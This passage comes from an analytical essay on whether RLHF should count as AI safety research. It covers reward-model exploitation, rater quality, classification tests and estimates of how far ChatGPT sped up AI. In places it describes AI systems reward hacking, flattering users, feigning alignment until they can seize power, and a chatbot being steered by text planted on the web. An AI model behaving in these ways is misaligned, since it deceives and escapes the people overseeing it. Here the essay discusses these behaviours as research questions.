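Shlegeris doubted that reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model was predictably worse than filtering. A commenter called LawrenceC replied with a case in which it would be. Suppose a model can write a million ordinary sentences, all equally likely, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one bad sentence that the reward model mistakenly scores at 100,000. If developers filter out every sentence that doesn't score above 99, they keep about 10,000 ordinary sentences and the bad one, so the bad sentence makes up about one in 10,000 of the results.

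Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty multiplies each sentence's starting probability by exp(r/β). To keep the bad sentence below half of the output, exp(100,000/β) has to be less than about a million, so β has to be above roughly 7,200. At that setting, exp(100/β) is only about 1.014, so the best ordinary sentence is just 1.4% likelier than the worst and training has achieved almost nothing. If β is much lower, the model writes the bad sentence nearly every time.

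Developers can deal with an error this crude by capping the scores. Errors that look like ordinary high scores are harder to catch, and a reward that withstands more optimisation has fewer of them.

The quality of the ratings is therefore central. The LessWrong critic had described RLHF in practice as hiring casual online workers to think about each task for a few seconds. A researcher who had worked on WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions using a web browser, objected that its contractors mostly had degrees, followed a 17-page manual, had to pass a trial and spent about ten minutes on each comparison. The researcher estimated that the difference between the critic's description and the actual process accounted for about a third of the effort on WebGPT, or about two thirds if the citations that the model supplied to help the raters were included. The critic accepted that "seconds"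 should have been "minutes", but thought that having hired contractors spend ten minutes on each comparison still did not change the underlying problem.

This argument comes closer than the critics' others to showing that RLHF is not safety research. It is right about projects that leave the ratings as they are and only make the training more efficient, because those do nothing about what people should reward. But it doesn't apply to work on getting people to reward the right things, which is work on specification by the critic's own account. The lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, gives some support to both sides. It attributes the central place of preferences in RLHF to the alignment community's wish to optimise for complicated objectives such as "human values", but it also treats preferences as an imperfect way to formulate the problem.

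### Whether safety researchers should leave it to companies

Companies need RLHF for their products, so someone will work on it whether or not safety researchers do. On one view, safety researchers should therefore concentrate on the failures that RLHF will not fix, such as models learning to win approval without doing what people want. A forum commenter made this argument but added that they had not thought about it enough to endorse it.

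Shlegeris accepts much of this case. He finds it plausible that someone trying to build human-level AI as fast as possible, without caring whether it was aligned, would use RLHF. He thinks research on making RLHF more efficient or understanding how it behaves probably helps alignment somewhat but may also advance capabilities. He would therefore rather researchers did it privately, and he does not normally recommend doing or funding it. He is much keener on research that uses RLHF as a component of better oversight.

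A reply to the forum commenter pointed out that some safety work on RLHF, such as Redwood Research's attempt to get a reward model's error rate extremely low, is unlikely to interest product teams. Other work concerns the method's faults. In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), an episode of Filan's podcast AXRP, the researchers' stated aim is to define mathematically how deception could arise in the systems companies already deploy. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF* calls on companies to disclose training details that auditors could use to spot risks. A company can sell a chatbot without doing either, so the neglectedness argument is no reason to leave such work to companies.

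According to the same reply, about a decade earlier people working on alignment had despaired of writing human values into a reward function. Now they took it for granted that large companies would train on human judgements by default. If RLHF improves the odds of a good outcome, that change is progress that safety researchers helped bring about.

One of Christiano's commenters argued that his work made no difference if companies would have adopted RLHF anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing things sooner and in a different way matters, and that most research in science and engineering has only this kind of effect, since someone else would usually have got there later. If companies wouldn't have adopted RLHF, he added, any harm would have to be weighed against the benefits, which the commenter had left out.

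The neglectedness argument has become stronger over time. It was weak before 2017, when most of the machine-learning researchers Christiano talked to doubted that the method was practical. After ChatGPT, few people still doubted it. But the argument is about where a safety researcher's time does most good, so it would apply equally to a topic that everyone agreed was safety research if enough other people were already working on it.

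### Reassurance and recruitment

Polished models may also make it harder to persuade people that AI is dangerous. Politicians and researchers in other fields may see a polite chatbot and conclude that the problem is under control.

The worry matters most to people who think AI development will change course only if people become alarmed. One of them is Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI. In *Appendices*, on the blog Cold Takes, she expects an eventual AI takeover if developers keep training more and more powerful agents on human feedback and automated rewards, even if they test for unintended behaviour and adjust the training to remove it. If humanity avoids a takeover, she thinks it will be because people became worried enough to switch to another strategy.

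Shlegeris agrees that companies will probably make models that are only superficially aligned, and that these will fool some researchers and policymakers. He does not think this makes RLHF research harmful on balance, because a little RLHF is enough to produce such models, so a boycott by safety researchers would not have made much difference.

His reply is convincing about later refinements but less so about the early work, because companies could use "a little RLHF" only after someone had made the method practical. For the early work, he has to rely on the claim that companies would soon have found RLHF, or some cruder way of making models presentable, on their own. For both the early work and the refinements, the argument is about harm, and it assumes that RLHF improves behaviour only superficially. If RLHF made models reliably safe, people would be right to feel reassured. Researchers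 have tried to find out whether it does, partly with benchmarks.

The recruitment argument concerns the word "safety" in a job title. *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Eevee, 2023) defends people who do safety work at large AI companies. "EAs" are effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has supplied many AI safety researchers. Eevee objected to a joke overheard at a party, where someone teased a friend for selling out by working at a large AI safety organisation, on the grounds that the organisation was advancing capabilities.

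In the discussion that followed, one critic answered that an organisation can easily call a job "AI safety" when its main purpose is to make money, and gave work on AI bias and setting up RLHF pipelines as examples. The critic thought such work might help a bit with safety but would mainly bring billions of extra dollars to companies building larger models. If a safety label is enough to attract talented and idealistic people to these jobs, the critic argued, it will make the world worse.

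*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* extends the charge to safety teams in general. It argues that looking serious about safety helps a company recruit idealistic people for capabilities research, and that managers can later move safety staff to projects they never signed up for. In discussing "align-washing", it adds that companies can use alignment work to fend off stricter safety rules.

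This argument cannot show that RLHF is capabilities work, because that is one of its premises. If setting up an RLHF pipeline is safety work, the person hired to do it has not been misled. The broad sense of "safety" can still mislead people, however. Someone who takes a job to prevent human extinction and then spends two years making a chatbot less rude may have been misled about what mattered to them, even if the job description was accurate.

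### Doubts about the whole approach

Some critics think that RLHF is a poor start because training on human judgements cannot lead to safe AI. Christiano discussed this in December 2022 with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Alfour's pessimism extended well beyond RLHF. He thought that companies were racing each other and that alignment was hard in ways people handle badly, because its central concepts are abstract and researchers get little measurable feedback on their progress.

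He also expected methods that work in the laboratory to fail in the real world. For example, researchers might learn to read a model's knowledge from its parameters, but a model that can keep notes on the internet may store knowledge where those methods cannot detect it. A model and its tools could also become part of a larger system that harms people without any one model having planned it.

Christiano disagreed about feedback. He argued that researchers can almost certainly study reward hacking, where a model exploits errors in its reward, and measure in the laboratory whether their remedies work. He put the chance of being able to study in advance how models might behave well only as a deception at more than 50%. He broadly accepted that RLHF would not help with the risk from larger systems. But he argued that if an AI proposes a plan that would create an unsafe system, the people and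 AI assistants evaluating the plan are supposed to notice, so either the evaluation has failed or the AI was already misaligned. On that view, the danger Alfour described depends on the quality of oversight, which Christiano's programme tries to improve.

If Alfour is right, RLHF research will fail to make advanced AI safe. It would still have been an attempt to do so, and researchers do not usually reclassify a field when its main idea turns out to be wrong.

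Christiano also predicted that companies would put between 5% and 50% of their total investment into what he would call alignment, depending on how serious the risks looked. Alfour expected 1% to 5%, and said it was hard to tell spending on alignment from spending on public relations. Christiano suspected that they differed mostly over definitions, because Alfour would not count some of the investment as real alignment work. Alfour agreed, and said this was why he did not trust the total as a guide. They also discussed whether companies might devote 30% of their resources to alignment and achieve nothing with it. The safety share of such a company would be 30% if work is counted by its purpose, but zero if it is counted only when it reduces the danger.

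## The case for judging each project by the problem it addresses

Some researchers think "Is RLHF safety research?" is a badly posed question, because people can use the technique for many purposes. They would rather judge each project by the problem it might solve.

Buck Shlegeris set out an early version of this view in his December 2022 post. He thought people arguing over whether RLHF was a promising alignment strategy or just capabilities research kept switching between different questions without noticing. He separated ten of these questions and answered each one, warning that he had written quickly and had not justified every claim.

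### Ten questions instead of one

Shlegeris thinks it would probably go badly if a company built very powerful AI using RLHF with unaided human raters and took no other precautions. Like Christiano, he worries that raters will misjudge actions and that a model could behave well only until it got a chance to seize power. He can imagine worse plans, such as training on automatically scored mathematics problems and hoping that the result is aligned. But he regards the RLHF-only plan as what a company would do if it hardly tried, and he doubts that many alignment researchers propose it.

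He gives nearly the opposite answer on whether RLHF in the broad sense could be part of a reasonable plan. The best plan he knew of was to fine-tune a model on the judgements of people assisted by AI and other software, with some of the training on inputs that a separate team had chosen to make the model behave very badly. He accepted that any such plan favours models that look aligned, so a failure would be hard to detect, but knew of no competitive alternative.

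Even so, he hesitates to call RLHF an alignment plan. He compares it with backpropagation, the calculation of how to change each of a network's parameters to reduce its loss. Backpropagation will probably be part of any aligned system too, but he would not call it an alignment technique.

The comparison with backpropagation is a good answer to the argument that RLHF must be safety research because safe systems will use it, but the two methods differ. Developers use backpropagation whatever they want a model to do, and it doesn't help them decide what that should be. RLHF gets information about people's wishes into a model, which is at least a small part of the alignment problem.

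Shlegeris sees some value in the early RLHF papers, for much the same reason as Christiano. He does not think RLHF is more dangerous than other ways of getting useful work out of a language model. He thinks it is probably safer than prompt engineering (choosing the model's input text carefully), because RLHF draws out more of a model's ability, so a developer who needs a certain level of performance can reach it with a less capable model.

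In the comments, davidad objected that the post spent most of its reasoning on questions that were already settled, since hardly anyone disputed that RLHF with unaided raters was not enough or that RLHF in the broad sense could be useful. In davidad's view, the question that should affect what researchers do is whether to work on methods that use RLHF as a building block, such as having AI systems help the raters. Shlegeris had said he expected a large fraction of the best alignment research to look like this, but offered no direct argument for it. davidad worried that careful reasoning about the easy questions would make readers trust the answer to the hard one. Shlegeris replied that he had not intended this, and that some people did dispute the answers davidad found obvious.

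Another commenter asked why Shlegeris was so much keener on these methods than on making RLHF work with fewer ratings. Fewer ratings would let developers use experts who take their time, which the commenter expected to help at least as much as several rounds of debate judged by hurried lay people. In a hypothetical example, a million comparisons at ten minutes each would take about 167,000 hours, while 5,000 comparisons at two hours each would take 10,000 hours, which fifty experts could finish in five working weeks. Shlegeris had made a similar point, but he worried that more efficient RLHF might also bring very powerful AI sooner. The commenter answered that the methods Shlegeris preferred would advance capabilities too.

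That exchange exposes a gap in the post. Separating the questions shows where people disagree, but someone still has to argue for each answer.

### Why one scale from safety to capabilities misleads

In *Defining alignment research*, Richard Ngo (2024) argues that "alignment" and "capabilities" are useful mainly for describing AI systems, and that sorting research by which of the two it improves causes confusion.

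One difficulty is that researchers can rarely predict what their work will improve. RLHF made language models more obedient and better at carrying out tasks coherently. Models that criticise other models' answers can catch misbehaviour, but they are also useful for making better training data. Ngo cites a finding that they spotted hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the mathematical theory of intelligent agents, kept some of its work secret because it thought the results might advance capabilities.

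Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Those who think alignment is very hard tend to regard most existing research as useless or harmful. Ngo thinks most machine-learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities work, because it improves performance in one narrow area and is unlikely to generalise far. He calls this applications research, and he thinks it is very misleading to compare the numbers of alignment and capabilities researchers without accounting for it.

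Unlike Shlegeris, Ngo prefers to look for two general features of research, since nobody can reliably predict the effects of a single project. He asks whether the work focuses on a model's worst behaviour, which may be very rare, rather than its average performance, and whether it tries to understand what happens inside models, not just make them work. He arranges fields of research in a grid on this basis. Scaling, which means making models bigger, is in one corner as the clearest case of capabilities research, and the theory of agents is in the opposite corner as the clearest case of alignment research. RLHF is in the cell next to scaling, as engineering with some attention to bad cases. Scalable oversight is in the middle.

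He calls these placements subjective, and they don't measure which problem a project addresses. An improvised filter that stops a model from helping to make a pathogen would score poorly on understanding, but it might prevent a catastrophe. The grid is better for deciding which kinds of research deserve more people than whether a given project is safety work.

A later review of Ngo's post suggested replacing "average case" and "worst case" with "fragile" and "robust". A fragile method is enough when developers can tolerate failures and fix them as they appear, but a robust one is needed when a single failure is too many. These terms make it easier to see why RLHF suits commercial chatbots so well. Developers can usually correct an embarrassing answer with more training, but they might not get a second attempt with a system capable of seizing power.

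In the discussion of Ngo's post, one commenter preferred to define alignment research by its main aim, arguing that people usually state their motives and that nobody can judge long-term effects. Ngo replied that a team could then build a more powerful model to study it and call the whole project alignment research. He added that, under this definition, readers couldn't tell from the papers of Chris Olah, a leading researcher on the inner workings of neural networks, whether he was an alignment researcher. Ngo also feared that funders would favour applicants who claimed to hold the right beliefs. But judging the work itself doesn't guarantee agreement either. Oliver Habryka thought Olah's work was close to irrelevant to alignment, based on Habryka's own view of the central problems.

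Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, objects to the scale for a different reason. People tend to assume that safety research makes humanity safer, while capabilities research brings powerful AI sooner. Critch thinks advances in safety and alignment almost always bring powerful AI sooner too, because when companies get better at making an AI do what they want, they use the improvement to release products faster and build better tools for their own developers. A truthful, obedient model can also help someone build a dangerous system by answering questions accurately and writing the code.

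Critch also thinks it could sometimes be safer for very powerful AI to arrive earlier. If it came late, a huge stock of computing power might already be available, and the AI might use it abruptly. Whether a technical advance helps therefore depends on who receives it and what they do with it, and he urges researchers to think about that explicitly.

This is a good argument against assuming that a project does good just because it is safety research, but it is no reason to stop distinguishing kinds of research. A vaccine laboratory does medical research even if its results could help someone make a weapon, and a technique for detecting deception in models addresses a safety problem even if its first user is careless.

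### How Anthropic divides its research

Anthropic, which has an obvious stake in whether RLHF counts as safety research, has proposed a middle category. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into capabilities, alignment capabilities and alignment science. Capabilities research has its usual meaning and includes improving reinforcement-learning algorithms. Alignment capabilities research, the middle category, develops ways of training models to be more helpful, honest and harmless, such as RLHF, Constitutional AI and debate. Alignment science tries to find out whether models are really aligned and whether those training methods will keep working on stronger models.

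Anthropic said it believed that developing RLHF was safety research. It argued that Constitutional AI and its work on debate would not have been possible without RLHF, and that more honest models can help with alignment research. It also hoped that developers would invest more in safety if doing so made their models more valuable.

The division is more informative than a choice between two labels because it allows for methods that are profitable and still aim at alignment. It doesn't settle how much weight the middle category should get. Anthropic's answer depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. If it is easy, existing methods such as RLHF may already be largely sufficient, and alignment capabilities work may be the company's most important research. If it is harder, the company expects to rely more on alignment science to find flaws in those methods. Someone with a different guess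 about the difficulty could accept all three categories and still disagree with Anthropic about whether RLHF does much for safety.

The middle category is also broad. As described, it includes a project that makes a chatbot more helpful, even if the only failure the project fixes is that customers sometimes have to rephrase their questions.

### Four tests for a project

These disputes suggest different tests for whether a project counts as safety research. Under a purpose test, it counts if its researchers are trying to make AI safer. Under a problem test, it counts if success would fix or expose an important safety failure. Christiano applies roughly the problem test when he says that not all work on RLHF is alignment research.

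A third possibility is to compare the gain in safety with the gain in general ability. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika propose this test in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a guide to assessing how research affects existential risks such as human extinction. They point out that a more capable model often scores better on safety measures as a side effect. For instance, more accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at noticing inputs unlike their training data. A method that only improves accuracy will raise that safety score, but no more than ordinary progress would have. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore want researchers to report both gains.

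A simple formula illustrates the idea:

$$\text{extra safety} = \Delta S - k\,\Delta G$$

A method's extra safety gain is ΔS − kΔG, where ΔS is its gain on a safety measure, ΔG is its gain on a general benchmark, and k is the number of safety points that usually come with each general point. If k is 0.5, a method that adds 10 general points and 5 safety points has an extra safety gain of 5 − 5, or zero. A method that adds 2 safety points and no general points has an extra gain of 2, although its raw safety gain is smaller. The main difficulty in practice is finding a trustworthy safety measure.

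Hendrycks and Mazeika apply this reasoning to RLHF, arguing that training on people's preferences across tasks such as summarisation and programming can amount to making a model generally more intelligent, because users prefer smarter models. Their checklist for researchers counts helpfulness and following clear instructions as general capabilities. They would rather researchers taught models lasting human values, or worked on specific parts of truthfulness such as honesty, since they consider simply making a model more accurate to be capabilities research. They also reject the argument that safety researchers must advance capabilities to study future problems, because others will advance them anyway and safety researchers can use the results later. Christiano and Anthropic would dispute this, since they think having a working version of RLHF early was valuable.

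Finally, a default test applies the neglectedness argument to single projects by excluding work that someone else would soon do for ordinary commercial reasons. In a forum discussion about whether alignment is neglected, one participant's example of work that would pass was figuring out what would make an AI intrinsically kind. A company does not need to solve that problem to build a profitable system, just as a person without compassion can be very good at a job.

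### Five projects under the four tests

The table gives judgements about a typical project of each kind. A particular project could come out differently.

| Project | Purpose: are the researchers aiming at safety? | Problem: does it address an important safety failure? | Balance: does safety gain more than general ability? | Default: would companies do it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper reward-model training | Sometimes; saving money is reason enough | No specific one | Probably not | Yes |
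| Tuning a chatbot for helpfulness | Mostly not | Rarely | No | Yes |
| Training refusals of bioweapon requests | Yes, and protecting the company | Yes, deliberate misuse | Yes | Partly |
| AI help for human judges on tasks they cannot check | Usually | Yes, the limits of human supervision | Depends on the method | Increasingly |
| A study of flattery in trained models | Often | Yes, models winning approval instead of telling the truth | Yes, if the study only measures it | Partly |

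Tuning for helpfulness does worst, but the result depends on which failures count as important. OpenAI defined alignment as acting as the user intends, and helpfulness tuning does make models do this. Someone in the forum discussion about neglected problems pointed out that, under this definition, a chess program that wins more often is better aligned with its programmers, because they intend it to win. If every shortfall from what a user wanted is a safety failure, almost all capabilities research counts as safety research.

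Refusing to help someone make a biological weapon scores well when judged by the problem it addresses, but it isn't obviously alignment. A model that refuses is acting against its user's intentions, though it may be following its developer's. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap separates "safeguards", which prevent dangerous use of the company's models, from "alignment", which prevents the models themselves from causing harm autonomously. Under those definitions, bioweapon refusals would count as safety work but not as alignment work.

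By default, work on refusals partly counts as safety research, because companies have legal and reputational reasons to block the worst requests but less reason to pay for the last few improvements. Similarly, a company will want to stop a chatbot from flattering customers so much that it annoys them, but it has less reason to detect flattery they enjoy.

The tests disagree most about AI help for human judges. An assistant that finds errors in answers can address the supervision problem, but it can also give a company cleaner data for improving all its models, so the result of the balance test depends on the particular method. The experiment with the small checking model, which helped human judges but made the solver less accurate, looks much more like a pure gain in safety than the critics that spotted errors in ChatGPT's data. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a list of topics that can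 advance both capabilities and alignment, includes human feedback, AI help with supervision and reducing flattery. Working on one of these topics is therefore hardly enough to classify a project.

Cheaper reward-model training is harder to classify than its row in the table suggests. A paper fails the problem test if its only result is that a company can buy fewer ratings. But a paper that might use the same algorithm would help with the supervision problem if it showed that ten slow, careful experts can now supervise a task that used to need thousands of hurried raters. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper about learning from feedback that requires specialised knowledge, includes a risk assessment based on Hendrycks and Mazeika's checklist. It says the work would help systems infer objectives that are difficult to specify, but concedes that better reward modelling might lead to more capable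 systems and bring forward the risk from them.

### Which tests a company could manipulate

Purpose is easy to misrepresent, since a company can open any paper with a paragraph about safety, and its researchers may sincerely believe that paragraph. Statements of purpose have some value when people made them before money was at stake, as the RLHF pioneers did, but a new project at a large company doesn't offer that reassurance.

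The problem test is harder to abuse, though a determined writer can link almost anything to a catastrophe. For example, they could argue that chatbots that misunderstand instructions might become powerful agents that do the same. A reasonable safeguard is to require researchers to name the failure and describe an experiment that could show their method does not fix it. Improving users' average satisfaction would not be enough, because a model could satisfy them through flattery.

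The balance test depends on which measures someone chooses, so it is less objective than its numbers make it look. A company could pick a safety measure that rises with general ability, or a capability benchmark that its method happens not to affect. Researchers also usually fill in the checklist for their own work. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper about controlling a model through its internal representations, reports that its method does not broadly improve general capabilities because it leaves the underlying model fixed and only nudges its behaviour. That is a fair point about the experiment, but RLHF's critics worry about nudges that make an existing model more useful, and Ngo lists this kind of steering among the ways that safety research can draw out more capable behaviour.

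Hendrycks and Mazeika's own examples leave similar room for judgement. In one, they assess a set of text adventure games for testing whether agents behave morally. They acknowledge that the project included faster software for generating text from a language model, which contributes to capabilities research, but they leave the relevant box on the checklist unticked because similar tools already existed. This seems sensible, but a company could make the same argument about almost any improvement that its competitors are also pursuing.

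Outsiders have better evidence for the default test because they don't have to rely on a company's claim that it would never have done the work for profit. They can check whether competitors with little interest in safety are doing it. This evidence is imperfect, because competitors copy each other and keep much of their work private. Oddly, if a company persuades its rivals to adopt a safety method, the method becomes normal commercial practice, and under this test the company loses credit for continuing to use it.

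These weaknesses matter more when money depends on the label. A commenter on *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* worried that AI companies could present capabilities work as safety work to collect government subsidies for alignment, and asked whether governments could tell the difference. Officials could not if they relied on companies' stated purposes, but they would have a better chance if they required each applicant to name a failure its project addresses and then checked what competitors were already funding.

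### How a project's class changes with time

The default test gives different results in different years because the neglectedness argument grew much stronger after ChatGPT. A paper that made reward models cheaper could therefore have counted as a neglected safety project in one decade and routine product engineering in the next, even with the same method and results.

The problem itself can also change. Ngo gives the example of adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. The standard example was once an image that a model misclassified. The category then grew to include jailbreaks, prompts that make a language model ignore its developers' instructions, and Ngo expects it will eventually include attacks that make models actively try to cause harm. Researchers may describe work on all of these as adversarial robustness, but work on the later attacks has a much stronger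 claim to prevent catastrophes.

A method can also become commercially valuable and still matter for safety. Ngo expects AI help for human judges to become important for producing training data, because people will find it increasingly hard to label models' outputs correctly without it. A company would then pay for such help even if it had no concern about losing control of its models. The work would still pass the problem test, because it would still address the supervision problem, but it would no longer pass the default test.

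*Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* applies similar reasoning to future work. Some people argue for deliberately making models better at the skills that alignment research needs, so that AI can help solve alignment. The post argues that those skills will probably emerge as models become more capable in general, whereas researchers still do not know how to reliably prevent even familiar problems such as flattery. Its author therefore expects the use of AI in alignment research to be limited more by a lack of trustworthiness than by a lack of skill. On that view, training a model to write better alignment papers would be a weaker candidate for safety funding than finding out whether its papers are honest.

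## Did RLHF speed up AI development?

In early 2023 Oliver Habryka and Paul Christiano each estimated how much sooner very powerful AI would arrive because of ChatGPT. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, and Christiano guessed 1 to 4. Christiano also guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought that date forward by a few days. There is evidence on several of the steps behind these guesses.

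### How the two estimates work

Habryka began with the premise that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. He put total investment for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, with about $100 billion in new companies and the rest inside firms such as Google and Microsoft. On those figures, ChatGPT raised the total by 2% to 5%. To check that one product could plausibly do this, he guessed that investment varies by about 50% from year to year and that half of this variation depends on which products take off. Products would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation, and ChatGPT for 8% to 20% of that amount. Habryka thought this reasonable for by far the biggest AI product of recent years.

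Christiano had complained that if people assigned causes this way, the effects would add up to far more than the variation they were supposed to explain. He later noted, in Habryka's favour, that when causes are independent, their effects partly cancel out and it is the squares of the effects that add up. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each have a $10 billion effect, because 100 × 10² = 100².

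Another commenter thought Habryka's total was too high. If a company invested $50 billion in a year, spending $2 on equipment for every $1 of salary and paying $300,000 on average, it would need about 55,000 people working on AI. The commenter guessed that the major companies would invest about $50 billion combined. This changes the percentage less than one might expect, because by Habryka's method a total of $50 billion leaves only $12.5 billion to attribute to products, so he would have had to cut his $10 billion as well.

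Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was counting, he accepted the 2% to 5% figure. He thought a rise of that size would bring very powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. His overall estimate for the ChatGPT release was 1 to 4 weeks.

Habryka got a higher figure mainly because he expected a good part of the money that followed ChatGPT to go directly into building more general systems, whereas much AI investment pays for applications. He guessed that each dollar that followed ChatGPT would shorten timelines three to five times as much as the average dollar of AI investment. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka reached 8 to 16 weeks by also allowing for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies.

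| Step | Habryka | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Investment added by ChatGPT | About $10 billion, or 2% to 5% | Accepts 2% to 5% |
| Weight of that money | 3 to 5 times the average | No extra weight given |
| Time saved by ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks | 1 to 4 weeks |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect | At least half | Small, no figure given |
| Would others have developed RLHF anyway? | Doubtful | Yes |

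The estimates in weeks are for ChatGPT. To estimate the effect of RLHF research, one has to multiply by the last two rows:

$$\text{time saved by RLHF research} = T \times s \times u$$

RLHF research sped up AI development by T × s × u, where T is the time by which ChatGPT sped it up, s is RLHF's share of that, and u is the fraction of RLHF's effect that would not have happened anyway. The middle of Habryka's range for T is 12 weeks, which gives 6 weeks if s is 0.5 and u is 1. The middle of Christiano's range is 2.5 weeks. He gave no numbers for s and u, but 0.1 and 0.5 would fit his arguments, and they give 0.125 weeks, or less than a day. The two results differ by a factor of 48, with a factor of 4.8 from T and 10 from s and u together.

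Christiano "wildly" guessed that his own work had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over four years. At 0.3%, that is about four days. The estimate includes his part in training early language models as well as RLHF.

### What changed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT

Habryka's large value for s rests on his claim that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He said a year and a half had passed between the two releases, probably without major updates to GPT-3. Both parts are wrong. OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020, according to Tech Monitor, and ChatGPT in November 2022, so the gap was two and a half years. The extra year helps Habryka's argument that rivals were slow to develop RLHF, but it also gave OpenAI more time to improve its models in other ways.

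*A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traces how OpenAI developed GPT-3.5 from GPT-3. OpenAI trained GPT-3 further on computer code, and in 2022 released code-davinci-002, a model trained on ordinary text and billions of lines of public source code. This model became the base for the GPT-3.5 series, including ChatGPT. OpenAI has not documented exactly how GPT-3.5's training differed from GPT-3's, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came before any human feedback. Christiano thought earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were far weaker than GPT-3.5.

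OpenAI had also been selling models that followed instructions for most of 2022. In January it announced InstructGPT and made those models the default for developers using its API. They caused far less excitement than ChatGPT did ten months later, which supports Christiano's view that a free chat window for the general public made much of the difference. One participant in the 2023 discussion disagreed. They had run small Turing tests on the model that developers were using and found its conversation unimpressive, but ChatGPT seemed much better to them on the day it came out. Others attributed the difference to ChatGPT's longer memory within a conversation, which one of them thought had nothing to do with RLHF.

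### Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003

The most direct evidence comes from two models that OpenAI built on the GPT-3.5 base. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised tuning, in which the model learns to copy good answers. Some of these answers came from people, and the others were model outputs that reviewers had rated 7 out of 7. OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF in the narrow sense. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI released text-davinci-003 on 28 November 2022, days before ChatGPT.

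Ye and colleagues compared the models on 21 datasets covering nine kinds of language task, such as judging the sentiment of a review. The models did about equally well on most tasks, but the RLHF model, text-davinci-003, did worse on two. On one set of laptop reviews, the supervised model identified the sentiment correctly about 86% of the time and the RLHF model about 84%. With three worked examples in the prompt, the figures were about 85% and 86%. Ye and colleagues conclude that RLHF makes a model's responses more human-like but does little to improve its performance on these tasks. *OpenAI models overview GPT 3 vs 4* (2023), a blog's copy of OpenAI's list of models, also describes the two as having "similar capabilities".

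These results count against the idea that reinforcement learning made GPT-3.5 much more capable. They are weaker evidence about why people liked ChatGPT, because few people signed up for it to do tasks like classifying laptop reviews. One commenter guessed that the two methods differ only modestly in producing good answers but more in avoiding bad ones, and that a company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares a great deal about the bad ones.

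The comparison measures only the effect of the reinforcement-learning step, because text-davinci-002 had also learned from human ratings, and it may understate even that effect. When asked which models had produced the highly rated outputs, Leike said they came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few from models that had only had pretraining. He did not say how OpenAI had trained the models in the mix. If some had gone through RLHF, then text-davinci-002 was partly copying RLHF models, and the comparison understates how much difference RLHF made.

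In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a LessWrong user describes spending months telling dozens of people about odd habits that RLHF had supposedly given text-davinci-002. None of them pointed out that OpenAI had not trained the model with RLHF. The misunderstanding was common. OpenAI's January 2022 announcement described RLHF at length and mentioned only in a side note that the models on sale used a "similar but slightly different" method. In a later forum thread, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, one person accused the company of lying about this for ten months. Another replied that OpenAI had not explicitly lied but had done little to correct an easy mistake. Either way, impressions from 2022 of what RLHF does to a model are poor evidence, because many of them came from a model that OpenAI had not trained with it.

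### The Sydney chatbot

Habryka's other evidence was Microsoft's Sydney, which he thought failed because it lacked RLHF. Even people who accepted Gwern's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney drew different conclusions.

One of them thought that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, whereas text-davinci-002 and LaMDA, a Google chatbot from early 2022, did not. Developers had trained both without RLHF, so good supervised tuning could evidently do better than Sydney. Habryka agreed that poor data might be to blame but was sceptical. He offered to bet that the chatbot would still fail much more badly than ChatGPT if Microsoft tried to fix it with more supervised training alone.

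Sydney could also search the web, which ChatGPT then could not. Gwern pointed out that some users were planting text online for Sydney to find, to steer its behaviour. The usual benchmark comparisons do not include web search or hostile users, so a small gap in accuracy between two models is weak evidence of which one a company could safely release to the public. That is a good reason not to read too much into the results of Ye and colleagues, and it partly supports Habryka's position. Sydney and ChatGPT also differed in too many ways for anyone to attribute the contrast between them to RLHF.

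The family tree is the most reliable evidence on s, and it rules out the claim that RLHF was the only real difference. The model comparisons suggest that the reinforcement-learning step added a modest amount. Human ratings as a whole probably added considerably more, since every successful OpenAI chat model used them in some form. An s of one half is therefore possible, though generous, for RLHF in the broad sense, but looks too high for the narrow sense.

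### Measuring the gain in computing power

RLHF might also have sped up AI directly, by making models more capable, apart from any effect on investment. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) measured the improvement from a range of post-training methods by how much extra pretraining would have produced the same result. If a model trained with compute C performs as well after tuning as an untuned model trained with compute C′, the method's compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the method improved performance as much as using five times the pretraining compute would have.

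Davidson and colleagues assessed InstructGPT using human judges' ratings of how well the models followed instructions. Supervised tuning improved the ratings more than a 30-fold increase in pretraining compute would have. RLHF then improved them more than another 130-fold increase would have. Multiplying the two gives a combined gain equivalent to more than a 3,900-fold increase in pretraining compute. Davidson and colleagues estimated that all this tuning used about 0.3% as much compute as the original pretraining.

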